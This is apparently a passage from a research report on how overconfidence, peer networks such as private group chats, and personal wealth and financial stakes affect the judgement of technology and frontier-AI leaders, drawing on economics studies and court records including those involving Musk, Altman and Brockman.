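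Malmendier and Tate review research that found chief executives with very low or very high optimism were more likely to lose their jobs than moderately optimistic ones. They also describe evidence that companies choose overconfident leaders when heavy investment can benefit the company, and that such leaders improve the results of mature companies during a change of strategy.

The benefits are clearest for innovation. Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe (2011), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, used the original option measure and found that companies with overconfident chief executives produced more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The link was stronger in more competitive industries. David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh found in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012) that such companies spent more on research, but also got more patents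 and citations for a given amount of spending. The additional patents and citations appeared only in innovative industries, and the companies' share prices were more volatile.

These results matter more for technology companies than the acquisition studies do, because research is most of what a frontier AI company does. A cautious leader might never have paid for years of expensive work on models that few people expected to succeed. But innovative companies may seek out confident leaders, and volatile share prices give executives more reason to hold options, so the type of company may partly explain why its leader is measured as overconfident. Patents also measure whether a company invented something others found useful, not whether it judged the risks well.

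### Founders

Founders seem to be more overconfident than hired chief executives. In *Are Founder CEOs More Overconfident than Professional CEOs?* (2017), Joon Mahn Lee, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Hailiang Chen compared the two groups at large listed American companies. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors, issued more earnings forecasts that proved too high, and were slower to exercise their stock options.

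Companies run by their founders have nonetheless done well for investors. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach found in 2009 that founders ran 11 per cent of the largest listed American companies, and that these companies spent more on research than others. Investing an equal amount in each of them between 1993 and 2002 would have beaten a comparable investment by 8.3 per cent a year, or 4.4 per cent after allowing for other differences between the companies.

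In *Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?*, Victor Manuel Bennett, Megan Lawrence and Raffaella Sadun found that founder-led manufacturers scored lower than other companies on day-to-day management practices such as monitoring performance and setting targets. Founders whose companies monitor performance poorly may have less reliable information on which to base their confidence.

These returns exclude founders who failed, and they don't show how bad a single decision can be. In 2000, Steve Case, a co-founder of AOL, agreed to merge it with Time Warner, and many people praised the deal. The merged company later wrote off $54 billion.

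### When other people bear the losses

Bold leaders who do no worse on average may suit shareholders but not the public. In the invented example below, each plan has an even chance of going well or badly. If the bold plan fails, it also causes harm worth 40 to people outside the company.

| Plan | Company's value if it goes well | Company's value if it goes badly | Average for shareholders | Average including harm to outsiders |
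|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 120 | 90 | 105 | 105 |
| Bold | 210 | 0 | 105 | 85 |

Someone with all their money in this company should prefer the cautious plan. But if a shareholder spreads the same money over 100 such companies with independent fortunes, the wins and losses should largely cancel out. The standard deviation of the bold plan's value falls from 100 to 10 per cent of the average, so this shareholder has little reason to mind which plan the leaders choose. If success were worth 230 instead of 210, the bold plan would average 115 for shareholders, and they would want a bold leader. It would still average only 95 once the harm to outsiders is included, which is less than the cautious plan.

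The leader and shareholders in this example need not be overconfident, because they may simply not count the 40. A law making the company pay for the harm might not change their minds, because a company that has lost everything cannot pay. Requiring insurance or safeguards before the gamble would work better.

Founders usually have much more of their wealth in one company than their shareholders do, which should make them more careful. A founder who is sure of success will not feel that pressure, so overconfidence removes one of the remaining checks on risk-taking. The same confidence that offsets excessive caution about research can also lead to too little caution about dangers to other people.

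Bold plans can also benefit outsiders. If success brought outsiders gains worth 40, the two plans would be equally good overall. This is a strong argument for tolerating failure in most new technology, where the public gets useful products and shareholders bear most of the losses. The argument is weaker for a frontier AI model that could do severe and irreversible harm, because gains from other projects may not make up for that harm. Shareholders would also be less protected if several AI companies took the same risk with similar models, because their failures could then happen together.

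## Evidence on peer networks and private group chats

Several AI companies might take the same risk because they face the same competition, or because their leaders influence one another. Similar decisions among friends aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because people tend to befriend those who already resemble them, which sociologists call homophily. The best evidence that executives influence each other comes from a business school that assigned students to peer groups instead of letting them choose their own.

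### Classmates assigned at random

Since the class of 1949, Harvard Business School has divided each year's students into sections of about 90. Members take all their first-year courses together, and the school later organises reunions and fundraising by section. It balances the sections by background and otherwise assigns students at random, so section mates start out, if anything, slightly less alike than other classmates. *Executive Networks and Firm Policies* (Shue, 2013) used the sections to test whether executives still influence each other decades later.

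For the 2012 version of the paper, Shue matched alumni records to data on about 1,500 American listed companies between 1992 and 2009, and found 596 chief executives and chief financial officers. The typical executive had two section mates and 14 other classmates in similar posts. Section mates differed from each other by about 11 per cent less than classmates from different sections did, both in whether their companies made acquisitions and in the yearly changes in their salaries and bonuses. The effects on investment and debt were less certain.

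Shue also estimated how strongly executives respond to one another. In her model, an executive's decisions depend on their own circumstances and, with a relative weight of γ, on the average circumstances of their section. Peer influence multiplies the ratio of the variance between sections to the variance within them by (1 + γ)². For acquisitions, this ratio was more than 35 per cent above what chance would produce. An excess of 35 per cent gives 1 + γ = √1.35, so γ is about 0.16. A change affecting everyone in a section, such as cheaper credit, would therefore produce about 16 per cent more acquisitions than if they ignored one another. Shue's own estimates for acquisitions ranged from 13 to 25 per cent, or from 8 to 15 per cent after she allowed for trends in each executive's company and industry.

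Contact after graduation probably contributes to the similarity between section mates, because the similarity increases after reunions. Each class holds a reunion every five years, regardless of what the companies are doing. In the year after a reunion, section mates were 25 per cent more alike than other classmates in changes in pay and 13 per cent more alike in acquisitions. Both effects were more than twice as large as in other years. If the similarity came only from teaching, such as a professor encouraging one section to admire acquisitions, it should not rise and fall every five years. However, the difference between reunion years and other years is less certain than the main result, with some tests reaching only about the 10 per cent level of significance.

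Executives' pay also tended to follow the pay of section mates who had benefited from a boom in an unrelated industry. Shue accounted for the performance of the executive's own company, so shared management skill is an unlikely explanation. Some executives may have bargained harder after hearing what their friends earned. Shue recounts how two members of the class of 1949 congratulated a friend on having made more money than anyone else in the class, about $3 million, and then mentioned that another friend must have four times as much. One of them recalled that the man they had congratulated looked as if his heart had stopped.

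Shue found little sign that friends improved acquisitions by passing on useful information. Acquisitions in the year after a reunion were 5.4 percentage points more likely to be in an unrelated industry and 6 points more likely to be paid for in shares, both of which economists associate with poor deals. Executives were also more likely to make an acquisition if a section mate had made one the year before, but no less likely if the section mate had made none. Someone learning from a friend's judgement should take account of the friend's decision in either case. Shue calls these tests exploratory, and investors did not react worse to the acquisitions that followed reunions.

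Few technology founders have a Harvard MBA, and most of Shue's executives ran established companies. She argues that any executive probably has a similar circle of close peers, even if researchers cannot identify it. For a founder, this might be the other founders in the same accelerator or those backed by the same investor. These circles could be more influential than a business school section, because their members meet more often and can invest in each other's companies. But founders and investors choose each other, so similar decisions within these circles would be much weaker evidence of influence than similar decisions within a section.

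### Ties and acquisitions

Executives outside Harvard's alumni network also make decisions similar to those of their contacts. Fracassi's *Corporate Finance Policies and Social Networks* found that companies whose managers share social connections invest more similar amounts, after allowing for common causes of investment. Similar decisions aren't necessarily bad, but three studies of American acquisitions suggest that personal ties often make these deals worse for shareholders.

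Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, studied ties between chief executives and their own directors at 2,083 companies from 2000 to 2007. They counted two people as connected if they had served at the same outside company, attended the same school at the same time, or been active in the same club or charity. Companies with many such ties made more acquisitions, and their bids cost shareholders an average of $473 million, compared with $119 million at other companies. The losses were concentrated at companies where shareholders had weak rights.

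Powerful chief executives were more likely to get directors with ties to them, so the ties could result from weak oversight rather than cause it. Fracassi and Tate therefore looked at directors' deaths and retirements, which seldom depend on a company's recent results. Companies that lost a connected director gained value relative to those that lost an unconnected one. This is hard to reconcile with Westphal's finding that chief executives' friends on the board gave more advice without monitoring less. But Westphal relied on a survey, and directors may believe they are being strict with a friend when they are not.

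Social ties between the leaders of the buyer and the target also seem to harm acquisitions. Ishii and Xuan (2014), in *Acquirer-target social ties and merger outcomes*, measured how many schools and past employers the two companies' directors and senior executives had in common. In 539 mergers from 1999 to 2007, an increase of one standard deviation in these ties reduced the two companies' combined share-price gain around the announcement by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, compared with an average gain of only 1 per cent.

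Ishii and Xuan suggest that executives who trust each other investigate a deal less carefully, prefer a familiar company to a better one, or stop looking for reasons to refuse. When the two companies' leaders were connected, the buyer was more likely to sell off the acquisition later because of poor performance. Yet the buyer's chief executive was more likely to get a bonus, and the target's directors were more likely to keep their seats. But many of the people the study counts as connected may never have met, so some of the effect could come from similar backgrounds instead of friendship.

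El-Khatib, Fogel and Jandik (2015), in *CEO network centrality and merger performance*, studied how central chief executives were in the network of American business. A central executive has many contacts and can reach anyone else through few introductions. More central executives made more acquisitions and lost more on them. According to the University of Arkansas' *Highly Connected CEOs More Likely to Broker Mergers and Acquisitions*, the buying shareholders' losses were 3.4 percentage points greater when the chief executive was at the 75th percentile of centrality rather than the 25th. Well-connected chief executives were still unlikely to be dismissed, and often received large pay rises and honorary degrees.

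The three studies probably agree partly because personal ties can make people less willing to object to an acquisition. A chief executive usually proposes the deal, and the directors, the other company or investors are supposed to test the idea. But the studies also cover roughly the same American companies in the same decade, take their biographies from the same database and rely heavily on share prices around the announcement, so they are less independent of one another than they appear.

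They also miss some benefits of networks. *Board Connections and M&A Transactions* (Cai and Sevilir, 2011) found that buyers did better when the two companies currently shared a director, who would know the target from the inside. An old classmate may be trusted but lack that knowledge. *Does social network connectedness affect acquirer merger performance around the world?* (El-Khatib, Jandik and Jandik, 2025) studied acquisitions in 30 countries and found that shared directors and well-connected chief executives were both associated with better results. *Stronger Together* (Tidmore, Jandik and Jandik, 2025) put the gains for buyers at almost 2 per cent with a shared director and 1.25 per cent with a well-connected chief executive outside the United States. The researchers suggest that chief executives elsewhere are less central, so their connections bring in information without making them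 too powerful to challenge.

Connections can also bring a company political favours. *Directors as Connectors* compared companies with ties to the winners and losers of close elections for American state governor. Those connected to winners gained 4.1 per cent in value relative to those connected to losers, and were more likely to receive state subsidies, loans and tax credits. The outcomes of close elections are nearly random, so this is good evidence that connections are valuable. It does not show that connected leaders make better judgements, and taxpayers may have paid for some of the gain.

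Studies of acquisitions also cannot detect deals that a friend talked a leader out of, because those deals are never announced. They cannot measure early warnings about products or recommendations that lead to good hires, either. Networks could therefore be more useful overall than their record on acquisitions implies.

### Silicon Valley's group chats

Databases of schools and directorships do not record what executives say to each other. The fullest account of such conversations among technology leaders is *The group chats that changed America* (Smith, 2025). Smith, the editor of the news site Semafor, interviewed about 20 members of private groups on WhatsApp and Signal, two encrypted messaging services.

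The groups grew quickly in spring 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had published "It's Time to Build", an essay calling for a revival of American industry. Sriram Krishnan, a consultant who later became a partner at the firm and then a White House adviser on AI, started a WhatsApp group called Build with a dozen prominent figures. Within a year he had started dozens more, on subjects from engineering to AI. Erik Torenberg, an entrepreneur, set up others independently. Members discussed business, but executives also commiserated about employees who wanted them to take public positions on race and transgender rights.

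Several groups lost the members who disagreed. One group, Everything Is Fine, included Andreessen, the conservative activist Chris Rufo, and writers who had signed or supported a public letter defending open debate. In July 2021 some of the writers published an article opposing new laws against teaching critical race theory. Participants told Smith that Andreessen attacked one of these writers, Thomas Chatterton Williams, in personal terms, and the group soon ended.

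The following year Andreessen asked Richard Hanania, a conservative academic, to set up a chat of "smart right-wing people" for him. Hanania left in June 2023 after arguing with members about Donald Trump's false claims that he had won the 2020 election. He told Smith that he had come to see the group as a "vehicle for groupthink". A friend of Andreessen's replied that it was Hanania whose politics had changed.

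Wealth seems to have mattered inside the groups too. One participant said that the writers "were bending toward the billionaires", including writers who prided themselves on their independence. Money gives other people a reason to agree, much like the status that attracted flattery in Park and colleagues' survey. Andreessen was also one of the most active members, so anyone who wanted to stay on good terms with him had many opportunities to agree with him.

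Members defend the chats as a place for arguments they could not have in public. Torenberg said that people who disagreed with the dominant opinions on social media in 2020 could debate safely there and find that they were not alone. In 2024 he started Chatham House, a Signal group that grew to about 300 people, to bring left and right together. Mark Cuban, a billionaire who supports the Democrats, regularly argued there with conservatives, and two technology investors who were friends argued fiercely about China. The members who quit in April 2025 included some on the right. David Sacks, an investor and Trump adviser, complained that the loudest members were obsessed with opposing Trump and asked Torenberg for a new group "with just smart people".

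These arguments are evidence that not every chat was an echo chamber. But members are under little pressure to listen to criticism that annoys them, because they can leave a chat more easily than a chief executive can leave a board meeting, and can start a more agreeable group in minutes.

Some members also joined to persuade the others. Rufo said the chats were a good use of his time because they let him "radicalize tech elites". Two conservative members of the Chatham House chat told Smith they saw it as a way to win centrists over to the Republicans, which was not Torenberg's stated purpose. Members then repeated the groups' ideas on podcasts and social media, and Williams said outsiders would think everyone had reached the same conclusions independently. A leader in several overlapping groups could similarly mistake repeated opinions for independent ones.

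The clearest case linking these chats to a business decision is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Smith notes that worries about the bank circulated in the WhatsApp groups shortly before the run, in which customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. The bank had suffered real losses, so a founder who heard the warning and moved the company's money was not necessarily misled. The chats probably made many founders act at once, but the same warning also spread through emails, phone calls and public posts.

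Smith's account contains less evidence about decisions on AI. He names none of the five heads of frontier AI companies as a member, and most of his examples concern politics. If the chats affected those leaders, it may have been mainly through the investors and officials they deal with.

### Musk's messages about Twitter

Most of the chats have disappeared because members set their messages to delete automatically. There is a better record of the advice Elon Musk received before he agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion in April 2022. Twitter sued him when he tried to withdraw in July, and the court published many of his text messages in September. *Elon Musk's texts reveal the billionaires, CEOs and celebrities* (Gordon, 2022) lists Twitter's founder Jack Dorsey, Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison and the podcaster Joe Rogan among those who encouraged him.

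Connecticut Public's *Texts released ahead of Twitter trial show Elon Musk assembling the deal* (2022) describes Musk's correspondents as a small circle of Silicon Valley's rich and powerful, along with their staff and advisers and a few reporters, politicians and would-be dealmakers. Many of them wanted something in return. Axios' *The powerful people texting Elon Musk before he offered to buy Twitter* (2022) notes that prominent people were trying to learn about the deal while advising him on how to improve the service.

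Some messages were declarations of loyalty to Musk. Jason Calacanis, an investor, wrote "You have my sword", the Columbia Journalism Review reported. Antonio Gracias, a former Tesla director, told Musk that free speech was a principle to defend with their lives. Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer, suggested that his company run Twitter, which he said would help democracy. Musk also rebuked Calacanis for inviting strangers to invest in the deal, because it made Musk look desperate. Calacanis's loyalty may have been sincere, but he also had something to gain from being involved in the purchase.

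Offers of money are usually more informative than praise because the sender has something to lose, but Ellison's offer was an exception. In April messages reproduced by HackerNoon, Musk invited him to invest in the Twitter deal and asked roughly how much he had in mind. Ellison suggested "a billion…or whatever you recommend", and Musk recommended $2 billion or more. Ellison was worth about $100 billion, so the risk to him was modest. He showed confidence in Musk by leaving the amount to him, but gave no separate opinion of Twitter's value. If Musk took the offer as confirmation that the price was sensible, he was partly relying on his own opinion again.

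Musk also heard disagreement. Dorsey thought a service like Twitter should not be a company, and suggested an open system funded by a foundation. The strongest objection came from Parag Agrawal, Twitter's chief executive, who had got on well with Musk as a fellow engineer. The Associated Press's *Musk's frenemy vibe with Twitter CEO revealed in court* (2022) dates the change in their relationship to 9 April, when Musk publicly asked whether Twitter was dying. Agrawal told him such posts were not helping to improve the company. Musk replied by asking what Agrawal had got done that week, then said that he would not join Twitter's board after all and that the conversation was "a waste of time".

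Agrawal knew more about Twitter than almost anyone else who wrote to Musk, but he also had a job to protect, so Musk had some reason to discount his opinion. Even so, the exchange shows how easily a very wealthy person can dismiss an unwelcome adviser. Musk responded to Agrawal's objection by offering to buy the company, and he fired Agrawal the day he took control.

### What messages can prove

Messages, like other internal documents, can show what a leader had been told and when, but it is much harder to prove that a message changed the leader's mind.

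The timing of messages can help show whether they influenced a decision. According to America's securities regulator, Musk already owned more than 5 per cent of Twitter by 14 March 2022. On 27 March, Ellison wrote that the world needed "another Twitter", and Dorsey made his case for an open system at about the same time. Both messages came too late to have caused Musk's original interest, although they may have encouraged him to buy the whole company. Similarly, Andreessen had presumably begun moving to the right before he asked for a right-wing chat, so the chat probably did not start that shift.

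The gap in opinion between a chat's members and outsiders can overstate the chat's influence, because the two groups may have differed before the members joined. Nobody recorded members' opinions when they joined, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 60 per cent of members support a policy, compared with 30 per cent of similar executives outside the chat. If 50 per cent of the members already supported it when they joined, and support among the outsiders rose from 25 to 30 per cent over the same period, the chat might account for only 5 points of the 30-point gap. Even a careful before-and-after comparison could be misleading if people join a chat just as their opinions are starting to change, as Andreessen may have done.

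The surviving record is also incomplete. When Ellison first wrote to Musk about Twitter, Musk suggested talking straight away, and the court exhibit does not show what they said. Journalists quoted the most striking messages from a long and often dull collection. Among the members in Smith's account, those who left after a quarrel may exaggerate the conformity, and current members have friendships to protect. Both groups were recalling messages that no longer exist.

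Shue could measure influence because reunions brought executives together on dates they had not chosen. The closure of the Everything Is Fine chat would be a poor way to measure influence, because a disagreement between its members caused it. Shue's results make it plausible that the chats influenced their members, who had more contact in a day than some classmates have between reunions. Researchers cannot determine the size of that influence from the messages alone.

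### Media of their own

Technology companies and investors have also founded outlets that present their side. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, started a page in 2021 to dispute press reports about the company. That year Andreessen Horowitz launched Future, an online magazine optimistic about technology, but closed it in 2022. Podcasts have been more successful. Calacanis and Sacks have hosted *All-In* with two other investors since 2020, and Andreessen Horowitz bought Torenberg's podcast company when it hired him in April 2025.

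These outlets mostly affect what the public hears, but they can also affect what leaders hear. A founder who gives interviews only to friendly hosts avoids questions that might reveal a mistake. If the host is also an investor, the founder may also hear praise from a peer. In Park and colleagues' survey, peer praise seemed to matter more than press praise.

Friendly outlets can still be useful. Hosts who have built companies may ask better technical questions than a general reporter, and a two-hour interview has room for detail that a news article would omit. A founder who dismisses criticism from newspapers may take it more seriously from a host who has invested in the company, if the host is willing to criticise.

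## Evidence on personal wealth and the views of technology leaders

Many of the people in these networks are extremely rich, and wealth could shape a leader's judgement in three ways. A leader may have a financial interest in one option, such as shares in a supplier the company is considering. Wealth may also insulate a leader from the consequences of a decision and from ordinary people, so that problems such as losing a job seem remote. Finally, a rich leader can choose and fund their own advisers.

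A financial stake can distort a leader's beliefs, because people readily believe in what they own, or it can give the leader different aims. Being insulated from a harm can also affect beliefs or aims, since the leader may not know about the harm, or may know and not care. A leader's funding of advisers mainly affects what the leader hears.

### What founders believed in 2017

In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) found that technology founders' political views differed from those of other rich people, which suggests that wealth alone does not determine such views. In February 2017 they surveyed founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Of the 4,245 people they approached, 691 replied (16 per cent), and they analysed the 603 who were American citizens or residents.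 Most were millionaires, and the typical respondent's company had raised well over $1 million in venture capital. For comparison, the researchers also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

About 75 per cent of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. Most wanted higher taxes on incomes above $1 million (83 per cent) and universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes (82 per cent). But 82 per cent thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74 per cent wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18 per cent of Democratic donors.

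The survey also asked people to choose between four combinations of policies.

| Preferred policy | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly, tax the wealthy for social programmes | 18% | 63% | 3% | 32% |
| Do not regulate tightly, tax the wealthy | 60% | 35% | 21% | 30% |
| Regulate tightly, do not tax the wealthy | 3% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
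| Neither | 19% | 2% | 75% | 29% |

The last column covers only about 70 people, so its figures are rough. The founders were not libertarians, contrary to a common assumption. Only 24 per cent said they would like a government that provided only defence and policing, compared with 44 per cent of Democrats in the general public.

### Whether the views came before the money

Technology founders may oppose regulation because they have a financial stake in companies that benefit from light regulation. Broockman and colleagues tested this by asking half of respondents whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93 per cent thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96 per cent thought the florists' was. Most Democrats and Republicans in the general public thought the florists' pricing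 was unfair.

Founders were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating finance, health insurance, and oil and gas. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.083 for these industries and about 0.095 for drones, self-driving cars and internet data. A stake in technology companies can therefore explain only a small part of the difference.

Founders might still have come to dislike regulation through running a business. In March 2018 the researchers gave the same survey to Stanford students, most of whom had presumably not yet made money from technology. Computer science students favoured regulation less than biology students did, and their mix of views resembled the founders'.

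This makes it likely that the founders held some of their views before they became rich, but the evidence is indirect. The students and the founders were different people, and a student who plans to start a company may already be thinking about its interests. Only a study that followed the same people from university until after they became rich could show how much their views changed. Most of the founders surveyed were also far less rich than Altman or Musk, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of having billions.

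### After the political realignment

In Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, Neil Malhotra considered whether technology elites would try to change the Democratic Party from within or leave it. By 2024, some of the most famous, including Musk and Andreessen, had left and were supporting Donald Trump.

No comparable survey of founders appears to have been done since then, so it is unclear whether most of them moved or only a few prominent ones. The 2017 answers suggest that founders could change parties without changing their opinions, if regulation came to matter more to them than taxes or immigration. Wealth by itself does not explain the timing, since Andreessen was already very rich when he endorsed Clinton in 2016.

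Newer research on technology workers does not settle the question. *The high-tech elite?* (Be'ery and Epstein, 2025) found that those in Europe held liberal values but were neither completely distinct nor uniform as a group. The data end in 2020 and cover employees, who may have little in common with the people they work for.

### What the richest people in technology post

In *A class for itself?* (2021), Brockmann, Drews and Torpey studied the 100 richest people in technology on the Forbes list. They asked all 100 for an interview, but only one agreed, according to Research Career's *tech elite views reviewed*. They therefore analysed 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had verified Twitter accounts, along with statements about their philanthropy.

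Judging by the words they used, the technology leaders studied put more emphasis on talent and effort as causes of success than American Twitter users in general did. They often promised to make the world a better place, but no more often than other extremely rich people did. A sense of mission may therefore be less particular to technology leaders than their reputation suggests.

A leader who thinks success reflects ability might pay less attention to advisers who have been less successful. However, the study did not examine advice, and tweets are weak evidence of belief. According to Inverse, the researchers warned that public relations staff may have managed the tweets and the letters about giving. A chief executive who praises hard work may also be trying to motivate employees. The other 70 people on the list may think differently from those who tweet.

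### Wealth and unethical behaviour

The best-known experiments on the effects of wealth come from Paul Piff and colleagues, who reported in 2012 that people of higher social class behaved less ethically. *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status* summarises their seven studies, in which higher-class people were more likely to break traffic laws, take valued goods, lie in negotiations and cheat to improve their chances of winning. In the last study, the difference disappeared when the researchers prompted people to think about the benefits of greed, which suggests that attitudes to greed explained the difference better than money did.

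Some of these studies were too small to be reliable. In the negotiation study, 108 participants played an employer and said whether they would tell a job applicant that the position would soon be eliminated. A sample that size has only an 18 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.1. An observed correlation must reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant, so if the true correlation is 0.1, any significant result in the same direction will be nearly double the true size or larger.

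Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle found mostly the opposite pattern in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (2015). In large, representative samples from several countries, higher-class people were more likely to give to charity and to volunteer.

Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025) repeated the negotiation study in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, which tested 35 published hypotheses on 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. They fixed their methods in advance and sent the plan to the original researchers for comment. Higher-class participants were no more willing to behave unethically than lower-class participants, and in most samples they were less willing. About half of the 35 effects were replicated, so the results do not discredit all research on social class.

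These studies give no good reason to think that wealth makes technology leaders dishonest, but they cannot rule it out. A sample of the general public contains few multimillionaires and probably no billionaires, and differences in honesty between people on low and high incomes may be a poor guide to how billionaires behave.

These studies also do not directly test whether wealth insulates people from ordinary life. A leader can be honest and generous but not know how long a typical family could manage without a salary. Researchers could ask leaders to estimate facts like this and compare the answers with official statistics, ideally before and after the leaders became rich. Until someone does, the claim that great wealth leaves technology leaders out of touch is a reasonable guess.

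### What the leaders own

Financial stakes are easier to document. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its prospectus lists what its founders own. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Amodei kept about 237 million shares after selling 3.4 million. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, his remaining stake was worth about $23 billion. The other six founders have similar holdings.

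All seven have pledged to give 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. If delaying a model reduced the share price by 5 per cent, Amodei's stake would lose about $1.15 billion, of which about $230 million would come from the fifth he plans to keep. The pledge greatly reduces his personal interest in the share price, but the amount left would still be enormous by most people's standards.

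A founder who makes a pledge may also still care about the value of the other 80 per cent. Someone who wants to fund medical research or AI safety has a reason to want more money for it, and may feel more comfortable pursuing a high share price for charity than for personal spending. Founders can also keep influence over shares they give away. According to the prospectus, Amodei can vote 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds, which are accounts set aside for charity.

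Anthropic's other leaders and advisers also own shares. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, who could be expected to advise on the cost of a delay, has about 9.5 million, mostly as options. The lead independent director, Reed Hastings, has only 9,410, worth about $0.9 million at the first day's close, but a donor-advised fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. Amodei may therefore hear similar opinions from people with similar stakes, even if each is sincere.

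The journalist Cory Weinberg reports that Zuckerberg owns less than 15 per cent of Meta but controls more than half of the votes. His stake gives him a strong interest in Meta's share price, and his votes let him ignore other shareholders who disagree with him about a plan. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has also given Musk shares with extra votes.

Altman is unusual because he has no direct equity in OpenAI. His salary was $66,000 in 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). He therefore has less to gain directly from releasing a risky model than a founder with a stake worth billions of dollars. His wealth comes mainly from other companies, so his conflicts of interest are more likely to involve OpenAI's choice of suppliers and partners.

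### Altman, Brockman and Helion

In May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer showed a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*. The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion Energy, which is trying to build the first fusion power plant and has no revenue.

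Altman testified that he was friends with Helion's founders and first invested in the company in 2015. In late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. The companies signed an agreement on future energy supplies in 2024. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. He left Helion's board in March 2026, while the two companies were discussing a larger deal.

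Business Today, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, which was running low on cash and had fallen behind on its promises. OpenAI would have received about 1.4 per cent of Helion, at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times the previous $5.4 billion. If all of Helion's shares were worth the same, the new price would have raised Altman's stake from $1.7 billion to more than $10 billion on paper.

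Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also had interests on both sides. He testified that he owned shares in Helion and a stake in OpenAI worth almost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman*, whose headline uses Singapore dollars. He also held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras while OpenAI was discussing buying it, and The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* adds that he had argued for a merger or acquisition. Brockman said he had told colleagues about the Cerebras investment, but not Musk, who was "sometimes hard to get a hold of".

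This is direct evidence of conflicts of interest, but it does not prove that money changed either man's judgement. Altman had invested in Helion years before he recommended it to OpenAI's board, so he may have done both because he believed in fusion. His friendship with the founders could also have influenced him. A better test would be to compare what he told the board about Helion with what he said about equally promising energy companies he did not own. The verdict does not help answer this question, because the lawsuit failed on 18 May on the ground that Musk had sued too late, as SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* explains.

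### Recusal and disclosure

Recusal stops a leader from making the final decision, but the leader may already have chosen which company to consider. Altman proposed the Helion investment and left the formal decision to others. The staff who reviewed it had doubts about its viability, and his support made some employees uneasy. Staff could object, but they knew what their chief executive wanted, as subordinates do in Prendergast's yes-men model. A stricter rule would also stop a leader with a stake from proposing the deal or discussing it with the staff who assess it.

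Altman's testimony about Reddit raises a similar problem. His stake in Reddit was worth more than $600 million when the company went public in 2024, and OpenAI signed a content partnership with Reddit that May. Musk's lawyer said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that other people had been in the room and that the board would approve any final terms. Having other people in the room would be a weak safeguard if they all reported to him.

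Disclosure lets listeners allow for an adviser's bias, as the leader does in the cheap-talk model, but directors cannot allow for a stake they do not know about. Business Today reports that some of the directors who voted to remove Altman in 2023 felt that, without proper disclosures, they could not assess how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. A new board later tightened the conflict-of-interest rules, but OpenAI never published the details.

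Altman's interests are hard to track because he has invested in hundreds of startups. Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line* reports that he has also pledged startup shares as collateral for a line of credit, which he uses to fund other investments. If those shares fell in value, his lender might ask for repayment or more collateral. A list of his holdings alone would therefore understate how much he needs some of them to do well.

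Public companies typically bar their top executives from taking large outside stakes and pay them partly in the company's own shares. Doing the same at OpenAI would reduce conflicts like the one over Helion. But a large holding in OpenAI would also let Altman gain more from releasing a profitable model whose risks fall on other people. A board worried about both problems could pay him more in cash, or in shares whose value also depends on meeting safety conditions.

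### Funding the people who advise

Wealthy leaders can give their advisers a personal interest in agreeing with them. In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a stake, then worth $10 million, in his family office, the firm that manages Altman's investments. Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, warned Musk that this might give Brockman a "greater allegiance to Sam". Brockman was later asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, and said he would not "say it quite like that".

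The arrangement shows that Altman gave Brockman, a close colleague, a valuable personal benefit, but not that the benefit changed Brockman's advice. Brockman's OpenAI stake later became worth thousands of times as much as the original gift, so the stake may have mattered far more to him. The two had also worked together for years, and Brockman may have supported Altman because he agreed with him.

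Outside investors may have similar reasons to please a leader. When SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to back Helion as well. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. SoftBank may have thought Helion was a good investment, but its interest in OpenAI gave it another reason to agree. Its support was therefore weak evidence that Altman was right about Helion, as Ellison's offer was for Musk's opinion.

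Earlier evidence makes this route plausible. In Park and colleagues' survey, chief executives who could help other people's careers attracted more flattery. One participant in Silicon Valley's group chats said that writers deferred to the billionaires. But wealthy people usually have high status too, so neither source shows how much of the deference was due to money.

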